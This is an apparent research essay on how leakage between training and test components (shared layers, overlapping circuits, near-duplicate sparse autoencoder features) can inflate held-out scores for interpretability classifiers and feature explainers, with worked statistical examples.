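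Alignment between heads can leak information when a classifier's inputs compare one head with another. In Mechanistic Validity's proposal, strong alignment with the reference head may show which test heads belong to the same circuit, so the reference head can reveal more than its own label. Holding out whole layers would not remove the problem, since the reference head can be in a different layer from the test heads.

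Descriptions based on activity can have the same dependence, even if they don't compare weights. In one text that Luger and colleagues studied, a head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the unrelated word "a". They traced this to an earlier head, which had read the name of a Zambian organisation and written features related to Zambia at the position of "a". The later head responded to those features, so its attention pattern depended partly on the earlier head's output. Statistics of the two heads' activity on the same texts are therefore not independent.

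### One initialisation and one training run

All the heads of a network start from one random initialisation and learn together from the same data. This may explain why the overlap in GPT-2 small averaged 7.65 over all pairs of heads, most of which are in different layers, compared with 5.3 for pairs of random subspaces, where it typically varies by only about 0.1. Yamagiwa and colleagues advise caution in using the random value for significance tests, but the difference suggests that training leads heads throughout the network to use some of the same directions.

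GPT-2 small retrained from different initial weights would probably store similar information along different directions. A classifier trained on raw weights could therefore learn to recognise the directions used by one network's name movers and fail on equivalent heads in another. Norms and effective ranks do not depend on the choice of directions, so a classifier based on them has a better chance of transferring, provided it does not rely only on the heads' depth.

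Comparisons between models give mixed evidence on how alike their attention heads are. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* found that the highest scores for a given operation were similar in different models, which suggests that the same operations recur. Xu found that models differed much more in which heads a task depends on. Switching off the previous token heads lowered accuracy on the IOI task by 82 percentage points in Pythia 1B, but raised it by 6 points in OLMo 1B and by 26 points in OLMoE 1B-7B. A classifier that predicts a head's role may therefore transfer better between models than one that predicts whether a head belongs to a circuit. However, these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the training run, because the models also differ in architecture, training data or both.

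The mix of roles varies between networks too. In models of about a billion active parameters, Xu reports that 43–78% of heads attend mainly to the first token. The share was higher in models trained on the DCLM dataset than in one trained on the Pile, and higher in dense models than in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token. Both this range and the 35–63% in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* depend on the model and on how strongly a head must favour the first token to be counted.

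Because first-token heads are so common, nearly every one in a random test set will have many similar heads in the training set. Where 78% of heads are first-token heads, even copying the label of a randomly chosen training head would be right 66% of the time. Heads with other roles are much rarer. Xu's searches for particular attention patterns typically selected 3 to 13 heads per model. A classifier can therefore have high overall accuracy and still fail on the roles that circuit research mostly studies. Its accuracy can also differ between networks simply because their shares of first-token heads differ.

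## How do shared tasks and shared labelling procedures link components?

Two heads with dissimilar weights can still have related labels, because researchers usually label a network's heads on the same tasks and by the same procedure. Shared tasks matter most when a dataset pools several tasks, because a classifier trained on a head's labels for some tasks may be able to predict its label for another.

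### Splitting a table of heads and tasks

The invented table below has six heads and four tasks. A 1 means that the head belongs to the task's circuit.

| Head | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the 24 cells is one item in the dataset. A head's weights are the same across tasks, so its four items have identical weight statistics, which uniquely identify it. A classifier can therefore memorise that heads A and B are usually in the circuit without learning anything about what circuit heads have in common.

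Suppose a rule gives each head the label it has on most of the other three tasks. The rule is right for 19 of the 24 cells (79%), whereas always answering 0 is right for 13 (54%). But the rule can't label a new head, so its test score depends on how the researcher splits the table.

| Split | Held out | Is the test head in the training set, on other tasks? | Is the test task in the training set, with other heads? |
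|---|---|---|---|
| Row split | Whole heads | No | Yes |
| Column split | Whole tasks | Yes | No |
| Cell split | Random cells | Almost always | Almost always |

If the researcher holds out six random cells, more than 99% of test cells will have another cell from the same head in the training set. A rule that predicts a cell's label from the same head's other labels works just as well under a column split, which holds out whole tasks. It fails under a row split, which holds out whole heads, but the training and test labels for each task still come from the same prompts and the same patching run. Holding out heads and tasks together removes both links, but the training and test cells still share a network and a labelling method.

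Behaviours can also resemble each other. Khadka trained a circuit-search program on twelve behaviours, made up of four wordings of each of three tasks, so holding out one wording would leave the other three wordings of that task in the training set. The seven test behaviours came from outside these three task families, which is a harder test. The program's inputs also limited what it could memorise, because they included each component's layer but not its identity, and Khadka recalculated the attribution scores for each behaviour.

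For the six test behaviours with published circuits, the program's circuits included 42 of the 44 components that earlier researchers had named. Random circuits of the same size failed to reproduce the behaviours. But if many heads serve several tasks, a circuit from one of the training tasks would be a stricter comparison than random ones.

### How many heads do different tasks share?

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) made the best-known measurement of how many heads two tasks share, in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, on the IOI task and on Colored Objects, in which the model reads a short list of objects and has to name the colour of one. For each task they used path patching to find the heads that most affected the answer, and kept the top 2% at each stage of the search. Of the 32 heads in at least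 one circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and a negative mover head were only in the IOI circuit, and three heads that gather information from the question were only in the Colored Objects circuit.

With this much overlap, a classifier could score very well on a held-out task by reusing memorized labels. Copying each head's IOI label to Colored Objects would be correct for 377 of the 384 heads (98%) and identify 25 of the 28 circuit heads. Labelling every head "not in the circuit" would be correct for 93% of heads but identify none of the circuit heads.

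The overlap would probably be smaller for most pairs of tasks. Merullo and colleagues chose these two because they expected both to need similar processes, and both involve copying a word from earlier in the text. They also note that in GPT-2 small, the IOI circuit shares essentially no heads with the circuit for the greater-than task, which involves completing a range of years.

Some heads seem to matter for almost every task. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small set of "universal heads" in several Llama and Qwen models, typically in the first or second layer. Switching them off often made a model repeat itself rather than just give wrong answers. In video transformers, *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) ranked heads by importance for recognising actions and found that removing the top 25% also substantially reduced accuracy on other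 tasks. In one of these models, V-JEPA, removing the lower-ranked half left performance on all four tasks largely unchanged.

How much heads recur across datasets also depends on their role. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) compared the top 3% of heads on seven datasets in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. Induction heads and heads that recognise the set of possible answers recurred more than heads that learn which answer goes with which input. A column split would therefore leave a classifier more to memorise for the first two roles than for the third.

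### Circuits that damage each other's tasks

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared tasks with less in common: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of science exam questions. The first version, from May 2026, covers seven models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani used gradients to estimate the effect of every attention head and feedforward block, and took the top-scoring components as that example's circuit. The components that recurred in nearly all the examples formed the task's circuit. They then zeroed these components' outputs and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing a random set with the same numbers of heads and blocks.

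Circuits for the same task were fairly consistent across examples. When each example's circuit contained 10% of the model's components, usually 40–70% of those components appeared in the circuits of at least 97% of the examples. Circuits for different tasks also overlapped, with Jaccard similarities typically between 0.46 and 0.89 in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, compared with about 0.05 for random circuits of that size.

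Removing one task's circuit often damaged another task about as much as removing that task's own circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on addition fell by 99% when Li and Subramani removed the addition circuit, and by the same amount on average when they removed another task's circuit. On the harder science questions, accuracy fell by 41% and 40% respectively. The difference was larger in the Gemma models. In one of them, accuracy on the colour questions fell by 68% when the task's own circuit was removed and by 42% when another task's was. A revised version of the study, with five models in its main comparison, used two improved attribution methods. With one method, removing a task's own circuit did on average only 0.7 percentage points more damage than removing other circuits. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points.

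However, these results mostly concern feedforward blocks. In the revised version, a typical example's addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contained all 28 of the model's feedforward blocks, so removing it would probably harm any task. Gemma 2 2B's circuits usually contained at least 20 of its 26 feedforward blocks. Two circuits with 22 of these blocks each must share at least 18, which gives a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.69 for the blocks alone.

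The overlap was much smaller for heads alone. Only three of the 672 heads in Llama-3.2-3B were in the circuits of all six tasks, although each circuit contained roughly 30 to 45 heads. That is still far more than chance, since six random sets of this size would almost never share a head. One of the three put 76% of its attention on the start of the text. Another attended mainly to the body of the prompt, and on addition, Boolean logic and IOI it focused on the words or digits that mattered for the task.

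Circuits of smaller units were also more specific to their tasks. When Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with individual neurons, a task's own circuit did 27–29 points more damage than the circuits of other tasks. SAE features in Gemma 2 2B gave almost the same result as its neurons. A classifier that only memorises which components are generally important should therefore gain less from a column split of neurons or features than from one of whole feedforward blocks, though no one has measured that gain directly.

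### Labels from one procedure

Shared labelling links components even when the dataset covers a single task. One patching experiment usually labels every head, using the same prompts, replacement inputs and cut-off. Any peculiarity in these choices can affect both the training and test labels.

Labels can also depend on each other directly. If a researcher labels the 26 highest-scoring heads as the circuit, one head can enter only if another drops out. With 144 heads, this gives a correlation of only −1/143 between the labels of a typical pair. Redundancy can have a larger effect. If two connections can each substitute for the other, ACDC may discard the first one it tests and then have to keep the second, so their labels depend on the order of testing.

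*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured how stable such results are in five Pythia models. The researchers ran ACDC three times on a copying task, each time with newly drawn tokens of similar frequency. The average Jaccard similarity between the attention connections found in two runs ranged from 0.32 to 0.70 across models. Tests found no reliable evidence that the different circuits performed different computations, so the distinction between circuit and non-circuit connections may be partly arbitrary.

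They also labelled each head's role from its attention pattern. For example, a head counted as a previous token head if at least 20% of its attention went to the previous token and this pattern clearly dominated the others. Halving or doubling the thresholds changed 7–35% of the labels. With the thresholds fixed, the labels agreed across draws for 77–87% of heads, compared with the 31–52% expected if labels were shuffled at random among a model's heads. These figures may not hold for circuit-membership labels obtained by patching.

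This instability limits how well a classifier can score without leakage. Suppose each head has one stable role, and labelling errors are independent between draws and rarely give a head the same wrong role twice. Agreement of 77–87% would then mean that about 88–93% of the labels are right, and a classifier that always predicted the stable role would get about the same score. To score higher, it would have to predict the errors too, which it might do if its inputs were attention statistics from the same draw, since a chance fluctuation could then affect both input and label.

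### When the whole procedure is off target

Labels can also be highly repeatable and still depend on arbitrary choices. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) ranked the heads of a vision-language model by how much they attended to the part of an image that a question was about. They then changed one aspect of the procedure at a time and counted how many of the top 100 heads remained in the top 100.

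| What changed | Heads in both top 100s (median and range) |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but a different half of the data | 96–99 (range only) |
| The set of images | 84 (78–91) |
| The type of question | 55 (35–79) |
| The tokens whose attention the score used | 49 (36–79) |

Kadir and Sonntag also tested whether the model needed the heads, by stopping them from attending to the image and measuring how far the model's confidence in the right answer fell. Heads chosen by the attention of the question's own tokens mattered more than random heads from the same layers, but heads chosen by the attention of the last prompt token did not. A researcher who only repeated the original procedure would have missed this and concluded that the labels were almost free of error. A classifier trained on the last-token labels might therefore predict them well on held-out heads and still be of little use for finding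 heads the model relies on.

Labels from patching also depend on the procedure. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked for the connections that GPT-2 small uses to make verbs agree with their subjects, separately for each of 1,000 sentences built from several templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the two. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) kept the task fixed and varied the settings of an attribution method. In one case, the Jaccard similarity between the resulting circuits and a typical one ranged from 0.09 to 1.

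Changing the attribution method can change a circuit about as much as changing the task. In the two Llama models Li and Subramani studied, circuits found for the same task by two attribution methods had a Jaccard similarity of 0.15–0.45. Circuits found for different tasks by one of these methods had an average similarity of about 0.37, judging by the circuit sizes they report.

Systematic labelling errors can distort a held-out score. Suppose 20 of 100 heads perform a function, and the labelling procedure marks these 20 plus ten early heads that disrupt any task when a researcher replaces their output. A classifier that has learned to recognise the function selects only the 20. It is right about every head, but it scores 90% because the labels are wrong about ten. A second classifier has learned to recognise whatever the procedure marks, so it selects all 30 and scores 100%, despite being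 wrong about those ten heads. A random split would preserve this ranking on average, because the training and test labels contain the same error. If the ten extra labels had fallen on heads at random, no classifier could have predicted them from the weights, and the second classifier would not have had this advantage.

This could happen with real attribution scores. They depend on how much a component's activation changes between two inputs, so they may favour components with large activations. Li and Subramani could not rule this out in the first version of their study. Mechanistic Validity proposes a classifier that takes the norm of a head's OV matrix as one of its inputs, and this norm affects the size of the head's output. A classifier could therefore use the norm to predict which heads the attribution method favours, whether or not they matter for the task. Relabelling the test heads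 by direct patching would help to reveal this. Relabelling them with new prompt templates would show whether the classifier had learned the circuit for only one wording of the task.

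## Are held-out sparse autoencoder features near-copies of training features?

There are far more SAE features than attention heads, so a test on held-out features can use thousands of items. But many features are closely related to others. One dictionary can contain broad and narrow versions of the same concept, and a feature in one layer often has a counterpart in the next. If the training set contains a feature closely related to a test feature, a classifier can do well on the test feature by reusing what it learned about the related one.

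Researchers usually measure the similarity of two features by the cosine of the angle between their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Many count a cosine of 0.7 or more as a match, and most pairs fall far below that. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, found an average cosine of 0.10 between features that respond to a single word in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, and 0.02 between the layer's other features. These averages are weak evidence about leakage, because one closely similar feature in the training set is enough to cause leakage for a test feature.

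### Broad and narrow versions of a feature

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, a broad feature often splits into several narrower ones. In a related effect called absorption, a narrow feature activates in place of the broad one in some cases. For example, a feature for words that start with L may stay inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) tracked such changes across dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In the smallest dictionary for one model, a single feature responded to 88–100% of inputs beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" or "as". In a dictionary of 2,048 features, its counterpart still responded to every "ah" input but to only 24% of "ab" inputs and 34% of "ap" inputs. Two new features covered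 most of the "ab" and "ap" inputs.

The new features were related but not near-copies. Peng and colleagues described each as a mixture of directions from their largest dictionary. The "ab" feature had a weight of 0.85 on a narrow "ab" direction and 0.36 on a general "a" direction, and the "ap" feature had similar weights. If the underlying directions are roughly perpendicular, the cosine between the two features is only about 0.12, and each has a cosine of about 0.3 with the broad feature.

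Broad features can also return as the dictionary grows further, so a large dictionary may contain both broad and narrow versions of a feature. In one dictionary of 131,072 features, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which one feature was a special case of the other, such as "Potatoes" and "Hash browns". Copying the label "Potatoes" to the "Hash browns" feature would earn partial credit if labels are scored by similarity but none if only exact matches count, so how much these related features can raise a score depends on the scoring method.

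Near-copies are much more common between dictionaries of different sizes. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, about 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in all five larger ones. If a researcher pooled the six dictionaries and held out 20% of the features at random, almost every one of these matched features would have a near-copy in the training set.

### The same feature in several layers

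Because layers add to the residual stream, a direction that one layer writes is usually still there in the next. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, traced features back through Gemma 2 2B by matching each one to the most similar decoder direction in the previous layer. In the first six layers, the origin of many features was unclear. After layer 18, few new features appeared and most came from earlier layers.

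Cho and colleagues found that 87% of layer 0 features in GPT-2 small had no match in layer 1, even at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.3. Only 16% of layer 1 features lacked a match in layer 2, and 60–70% of features persisted from each later layer to the next. In Gemma 2 2B, the share without a match fell from 83% between the first two layers to less than 5% in later layers. A threshold of 0.3 is loose, so many of these matches are not near-copies. But the descriptions of the most persistent pairs in GPT-2 small had an average similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.16 in the comparison group.

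The Gemma figures may be too high. The team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it started from the same random seed (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025). Paulo and Belrose warn that the shared seed probably contributed to the good matches between layers in *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024). The warning also applies to the Gemma results of Laptev and colleagues and Cho and colleagues, who used the same collection.

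A shared seed probably doesn't fully explain why features match across adjacent layers. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that most GPT-2 features with a match in the next layer reappear whatever the seed. If the seed had created the matches, they should have been common among seed-dependent features too.

Randomly splitting features pooled from all layers does not make the test set independent of the training set, because a test feature that persists through several layers will usually have a counterpart in the training set. Holding out a single layer does not solve this problem, because the layers on both sides of it remain in the training set.

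### Testing on a second dictionary

A researcher might try to avoid near-copies of training features by training a second dictionary from a new seed and testing on its features. How well this works depends on how many features the two dictionaries share. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the other dictionary, with cosines of at least 0.7. For a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30% of them. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features shared 42%. Across nine Pythia dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others.

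Gerasimov and colleagues found more overlap in GPT-2. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on layer 7, and a typical feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and a tenth in at most 5%. They compared only decoder directions, which would tend to raise the overlap. Their dictionaries were also smaller, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow.

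Dictionaries still share features when their training data also differs. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on different collections of text and found matches for 26–59% of the features.

A second dictionary therefore contains some features that have near-copies in the first and some that don't. A classifier's average score on it depends on the proportions, so researchers should report the two groups separately. But a lower score on the unshared features would not prove that the classifier relied on near-copies, because these features also differ in other ways. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that rarely reappear are active on fewer tokens (0.18%, compared with 0.44% for stable features) and that their descriptions predict their activity less well. Many respond to fragments of words. Given only the descriptions, the language model GPT-5 could distinguish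 the two groups with 88% accuracy.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested a component classifier directly on a second dictionary, which is rare. They trained a logistic regression to predict from a feature's decoder direction whether the feature was unstable, meaning that it rarely or never reappeared. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was nearly the same on the original dictionary as on one from another seed, at about 0.73 under the strictest definition of "unstable" and 0.67 under a looser one.

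This success does not show that the classifier would work on another layer or network. Stable features have near-copies in the second dictionary by definition, so the classifier can recognise them there. Unstable features have no near-copies, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that they occupy much the same region of activation space in every run. A classifier that had learned only where that region lies in layer 7 of GPT-2 would therefore also transfer between seeds.

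### An explainer compared with copying

The best evidence on how much similar training features help with held-out ones comes from Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained language models, called explainers, to describe the SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B. The main explainer was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B. It received a feature's layer number and its direction, which took the place of a word in the prompt, and learned to produce the description given on Neuronpedia, a website with machine-written descriptions of SAE features.

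The test set had 1,550 features, 50 from each of the 31 layers with descriptions available. The paper's main text gives the dictionary size as 131,000 features per layer, but an appendix gives 32,000 per layer or 131,000 in total. The first figure is almost certainly right, because the dictionaries are 32 times as wide as the 4,096-dimensional residual stream, which makes 131,072 features. The paper also equates 1,024 features per layer with 0.8% of the training data, which implies about the same number.

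Holding out 50 features from 131,072 leaves 99.96% of the layer's dictionary for training, so if a test feature has a close relative in its layer, that relative is almost certainly available for training. Results from this split can support claims about the last few unlabelled features in a dictionary, but not about a dictionary in which only 1% of the features have labels.

Li and colleagues included a baseline that addresses the problem directly by copying the description of the training feature most similar to each test feature. One version searches all layers, and another, defined in Appendix B.2, searches only the test feature's own layer. A third baseline, SelfIE, involves no training and instead inserts the feature's direction in place of a word and asks the original model what the word means.

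The language model GPT-4.1-mini rated how similar each answer was to the Neuronpedia description, from 0 (unrelated) to 100 (very similar). For a second measure, the simulator score, another model uses a description to predict the feature's activity on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activity, multiplied by 100. The simulator score also works for vectors that have no Neuronpedia description, so Li and colleagues used it to test the explainers on full activations (the whole residual stream at one token) and on differences between the activations for two prompts, such as one about Rome and one about Paris.

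| Method | Held-out features (judge) | Held-out features (simulator) | Full activations (simulator) | Activation differences (simulator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Copying from any layer | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Copying from the same layer | 53.9 | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B (SelfIE) | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

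The judge gives copying alone more than three-quarters of the score it gives the trained explainer. Copying does better when it can search all layers, as expected if many features persist across layers. The explainer's descriptions also depended little on the layer. When Li and colleagues removed the layer number from the question, 77% of the words and word pieces in the answers stayed the same.

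Copying may do well with the judge partly because of style. It beats the untrained model by 18 points on the judge's scale but trails it by three points on the simulator score. Copied descriptions always have the wording and level of detail typical of Neuronpedia, which may raise their scores when the judge compares them with other Neuronpedia descriptions. The trained explainer has the same advantage, so the simulator score is probably a fairer comparison with the untrained model.

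Scores for Gemma 2 9B were lower but followed a similar pattern. The base model scored 43.5 after training and its instruction-tuned version 57.1, compared with 32.4 for copying from any layer, 33.1 for copying from the same layer and 24.1 for the untrained model. Searching all layers gave no advantage, so counterparts in other layers do not always make copying easier.

### What a lead over copying leaves open

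The trained Llama explainer beats copying by 18 points, with a standard error of about one point, so it must do more than look up the nearest training feature. But it could still depend on training features that resemble the test feature, in at least two ways.

An explainer can average out errors in its training labels that copying would reproduce. Suppose a test feature has five equally close relatives, each with a 70% chance of having the right description. Copying one of them would be right 70% of the time. An explainer that followed the majority would be right 84% of the time if the errors were independent, even if it could not describe features that lack relatives. Errors in Neuronpedia's descriptions seem to be common. When Li and colleagues examined 100 answers that the judge had scored 0, they attributed over 40% of the failures to poor Neuronpedia descriptions and about 27% to clear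 mistakes by the explainer.

An explainer can also combine several training features, none of which is close to the test feature. If a test direction is an equal mixture of four perpendicular training directions, its cosine with each is 0.5. None would count as a match at a threshold of 0.7, but together they determine the test direction completely. Peng and colleagues broke some features down into mixtures, which suggests that this is realistic.

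Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same Llama features. On held-out features, it beat copying by 12 points on the judge's score and seven on the simulator score. On full activations it scored 21.1, about half as much as either version of copying. A researcher who tested it only on held-out features would have concluded that it could explain Llama's activations fairly well.

The Llama explainer did much better on new kinds of vectors. It beat the best baseline by six points on full activations and by three on activation differences. These leads are smaller than its lead on held-out features, but they are evidence that it learned something that applies beyond the dictionary.

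The scaling curves also show that the Llama explainer did best with few training features. With 1,024 per layer, it reached 71% of its final judge score, or about 54 points. Copying reached 55% of its final score (about 32 points) and Qwen only 35% (about 25 points), both below the untrained Llama model. With so few training features, most test features have no close relative in the training set. Even a feature with 20 close relatives across the network would have only about a 15% chance of having one there. The Llama explainer still scored 14 points more than the untrained model, so near-copies can explain little of that gain.

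The explainer's score then rose by about 22 points as the training set grew to full size. Some of the rise may come from features similar to the held-out ones returning to the training set, and some from training on more examples of the task. We can't tell from the curve how much each contributed.

### Plotting the score against distance

Researchers can examine more directly how the score depends on similar training features. They can group the test features by their highest cosine similarity to any training feature in any layer, then report the average score for each group. This requires no further training.

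The invented example below uses three groups of equal size to show what an overall average can hide. Both explainers average 76 and copying averages 58, which are close to the judge scores for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Nearest training feature | Copying | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 80 | 82 | 96 |
| Moderately close | 60 | 76 | 92 |
| Distant | 35 | 70 | 40 |

Explainer A would be useful for a feature unlike any in the training set, while Explainer B would do about as well as a model with no training. The published averages for Llama-3.1-8B are consistent with either explainer, but its results with little training data make Explainer A more likely.

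The test set is large enough for such a comparison. The standard error is 0.9 points for 1,550 features, so it would be about two points for a fifth of them, and a drop from 70 to 40 would be obvious.

The amount of leakage found also depends on the matching rule. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which compares dictionaries before and after removing some of a model's weights, prefers to count only pairs in which each feature is the other's nearest neighbour. That rule would miss some leakage, because one training feature can be the nearest neighbour of several test features and help with all of them. The paper's one-way match rate is better for measuring leakage because it counts every feature that has a match above a threshold in the other dictionary.

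The highest cosine would also miss a test direction that is a mixture of several training directions. As a second distance, the researcher should report how much of the test direction remains unexplained after fitting it with, say, its ten nearest training directions. The fit has to use only a few directions because a dictionary has many more features than the residual stream has dimensions, so a combination of all its features could usually reproduce any direction exactly.

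The score could fall with distance even without copying, because distant features may be rarer, harder to describe or more poorly labelled, as features that rarely reappear across seeds tend to be. Plotting the untrained model's score for the same groups would help, since it shows how difficulty varies without a training set to copy from. To establish that copying causes the fall, researchers would have to retrain the explainer without the training features similar to the held-out ones, for instance by keeping clusters of similar features on the same side of the split.

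### Similarity checks in later explainers

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained explainers for Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma 2 models. Each explainer first learned from Neuronpedia descriptions, then wrote several descriptions of further features. Another model wrote texts to fit each description, and training rewarded descriptions whose texts activated the feature. The paper then tested the explainers on features not used in training.

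The SAEExplainer comparison has no baseline that copies the description of the nearest training feature, but other results make simple copying an unlikely explanation for its performance. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, SAEExplainer scored 58.4 on a measure of how reliably texts written from a description activate the feature, while Neuronpedia's default descriptions of the same features scored 33.9. Copying a neighbouring feature's default description would presumably do no better than using the feature's own. Interpolation remains possible, because the explainer could have learned improved descriptions of similar features during training.

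He et al. compared 2,000 held-out features with one another to see whether unlike features received much the same description. By their measure, this happened for 15.9% of Neuronpedia's descriptions and 3.7% of SAEExplainer's. A check for leakage would compare the held-out features with the training features. It might find pairs like one in their analysis, where one feature responds to "has", the other responds to "have", and SAEExplainer described them in nearly the same words. If one were in the training set and the other in the test set, copying the training feature's description would give a nearly correct answer.

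Filtering features for quality would not remove such pairs. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to select features with a single, clear meaning, and both the "has" and "have" features could pass. Such a filter might even increase the share of near-copies. In GPT-2, the features with the most accurate descriptions tended to reappear across seeds, and these were also the most likely to have a match in the next layer.

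## How far can dependence inflate a held-out score?

A near-copy in the training set can reveal a test component's label. Two heads in the same layer usually have less in common, so one head's label is a weaker clue to the other's. How much such clues raise a score depends mainly on how strongly the labels cluster by group and how many members of the test component's group are in the training set.

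### Own effects and shared effects

Statisticians often describe grouped data as the sum of an item's own effect and an effect it shares with its group. For head j in layer i, such a model is

y_ij = x_ij·β + b_i + ε_ij

Here y_ij is the quantity to predict, such as how much the network's output changes when a researcher switches the head off. x_ij·β is the part that the head's own description predicts, b_i is the same for every head in the layer, and ε_ij is the remainder.

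Under a random split, the classifier can estimate b_i from the labels of training heads in the same layer. It cannot estimate b_i from the training labels for a layer that has no heads in the training set, because each layer has its own b_i.

If the descriptions predict nothing, the possible gain can be calculated directly. Let ρ be the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in y that lies between layers, and let k be the number of training heads in the test head's layer. The best linear prediction from those k heads explains a share kρ²/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) of the variation in y. With 12 heads in a layer and five-fold cross-validation, k is about nine.

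| Intraclass correlation | Variation explained under a random split | Variation explained in a new layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 34% | 0% |

Weak clustering therefore adds little to a score. The gain is also smaller when the training set contains few relatives. With only one relative, an intraclass correlation of 0.2 yields 4% instead of 14%.

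The classifier can benefit without being given the layer number, because inputs such as weight norms vary with depth. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019) show in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* that even a regression that estimates only β, and not b_i, can look better than it is, because the shared effects in the training data influence its estimate of β.

### When random cross-validation is unbiased

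Rabinowicz and Rosset prove that, for any learning algorithm, cross-validation is unbiased if the test items are related to the training items in the same way that future items will be. This matches Kapoor and Narayanan's exception for a shared dependence structure. Bias arises when the training data are more informative about the test items than about future ones.

When the condition fails, a researcher can keep the random split and correct the score. For squared error and linear models, Rabinowicz and Rosset show that cross-validation underestimates the error by

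2 × (C_cv − C_new)

where C_cv is the average covariance between predictions and true values in cross-validation, and C_new is the same covariance for future items. If the future items come from groups unrelated to the training groups, C_new is zero. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, extend the result to any learning algorithm and to other measures of error. For a classifier whose predictions and labels are all 0 or 1, the same formula gives the inflation in accuracy.

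### An example with 12 layers

This example uses a hypothetical network of 12 layers with 12 heads each. A head is positive with probability 10/12 in six of the layers and 2/12 in the other six, and nothing else predicts its label. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the labels match these proportions exactly, so half of the 144 heads are positive.

A classifier that recognises the layer can give each test head the most common label among that layer's training heads. Under a random split, it is right for ten heads in every layer, or 83% overall, and its AUC over all the heads is also 0.83. But it gives every head in a layer the same score, so it can't distinguish between them, and its AUC within each layer is 0.5.

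If a new layer is equally likely to be mostly positive or mostly negative, the classifier's accuracy there will be 50% on average. The correction gives the same answer. Under the random split, half of the predictions and half of the labels are positive, and both are positive for 60 of the 144 heads. Their covariance is 60/144 − 1/4 = 1/6, so the inflation is 2 × 1/6, or 33 percentage points. Subtracting this from the random-split accuracy of 83% leaves 50%.

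Holding out one layer at a time gives a score of 17%. The classifier now has no training heads in the test layer, so suppose it predicts the most common label in the whole training set. If the held-out layer is mostly positive, the other 11 layers have 62 positive heads and 70 negative ones, so the classifier labels the whole layer negative and is right for two heads out of 12. It makes the opposite mistake on a mostly negative layer. The blocked score is as far below the true 50% as the random score is above it.

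*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes the same mechanism for single items. Removing a positive item makes the training set slightly more negative, and vice versa. When the classes are balanced, a predictor that always outputs the mean training label has an AUC of 0. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers trained on random data also score consistently below 0.5.

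This happens when researchers pool the predictions from all the folds before calculating the AUC. If the classifier in the 12-layer example outputs the share of positive heads in its training set, its pooled AUC is 0.17. Its AUC is 0.5 when calculated separately within each held-out layer, which is correct for a classifier that uses no information about individual heads.

The score of 17% also depends on the exact balance between the two kinds of layers. With eight mostly positive layers and four mostly negative ones, removing a layer never changes the majority, so the blocked score would be 61%, the same as for always answering "positive".

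### How many independent heads are 144 heads worth?

Shared effects also reduce the information in the data. With m heads per layer, n heads carry as much information about an average as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent heads. The denominator is called the design effect.

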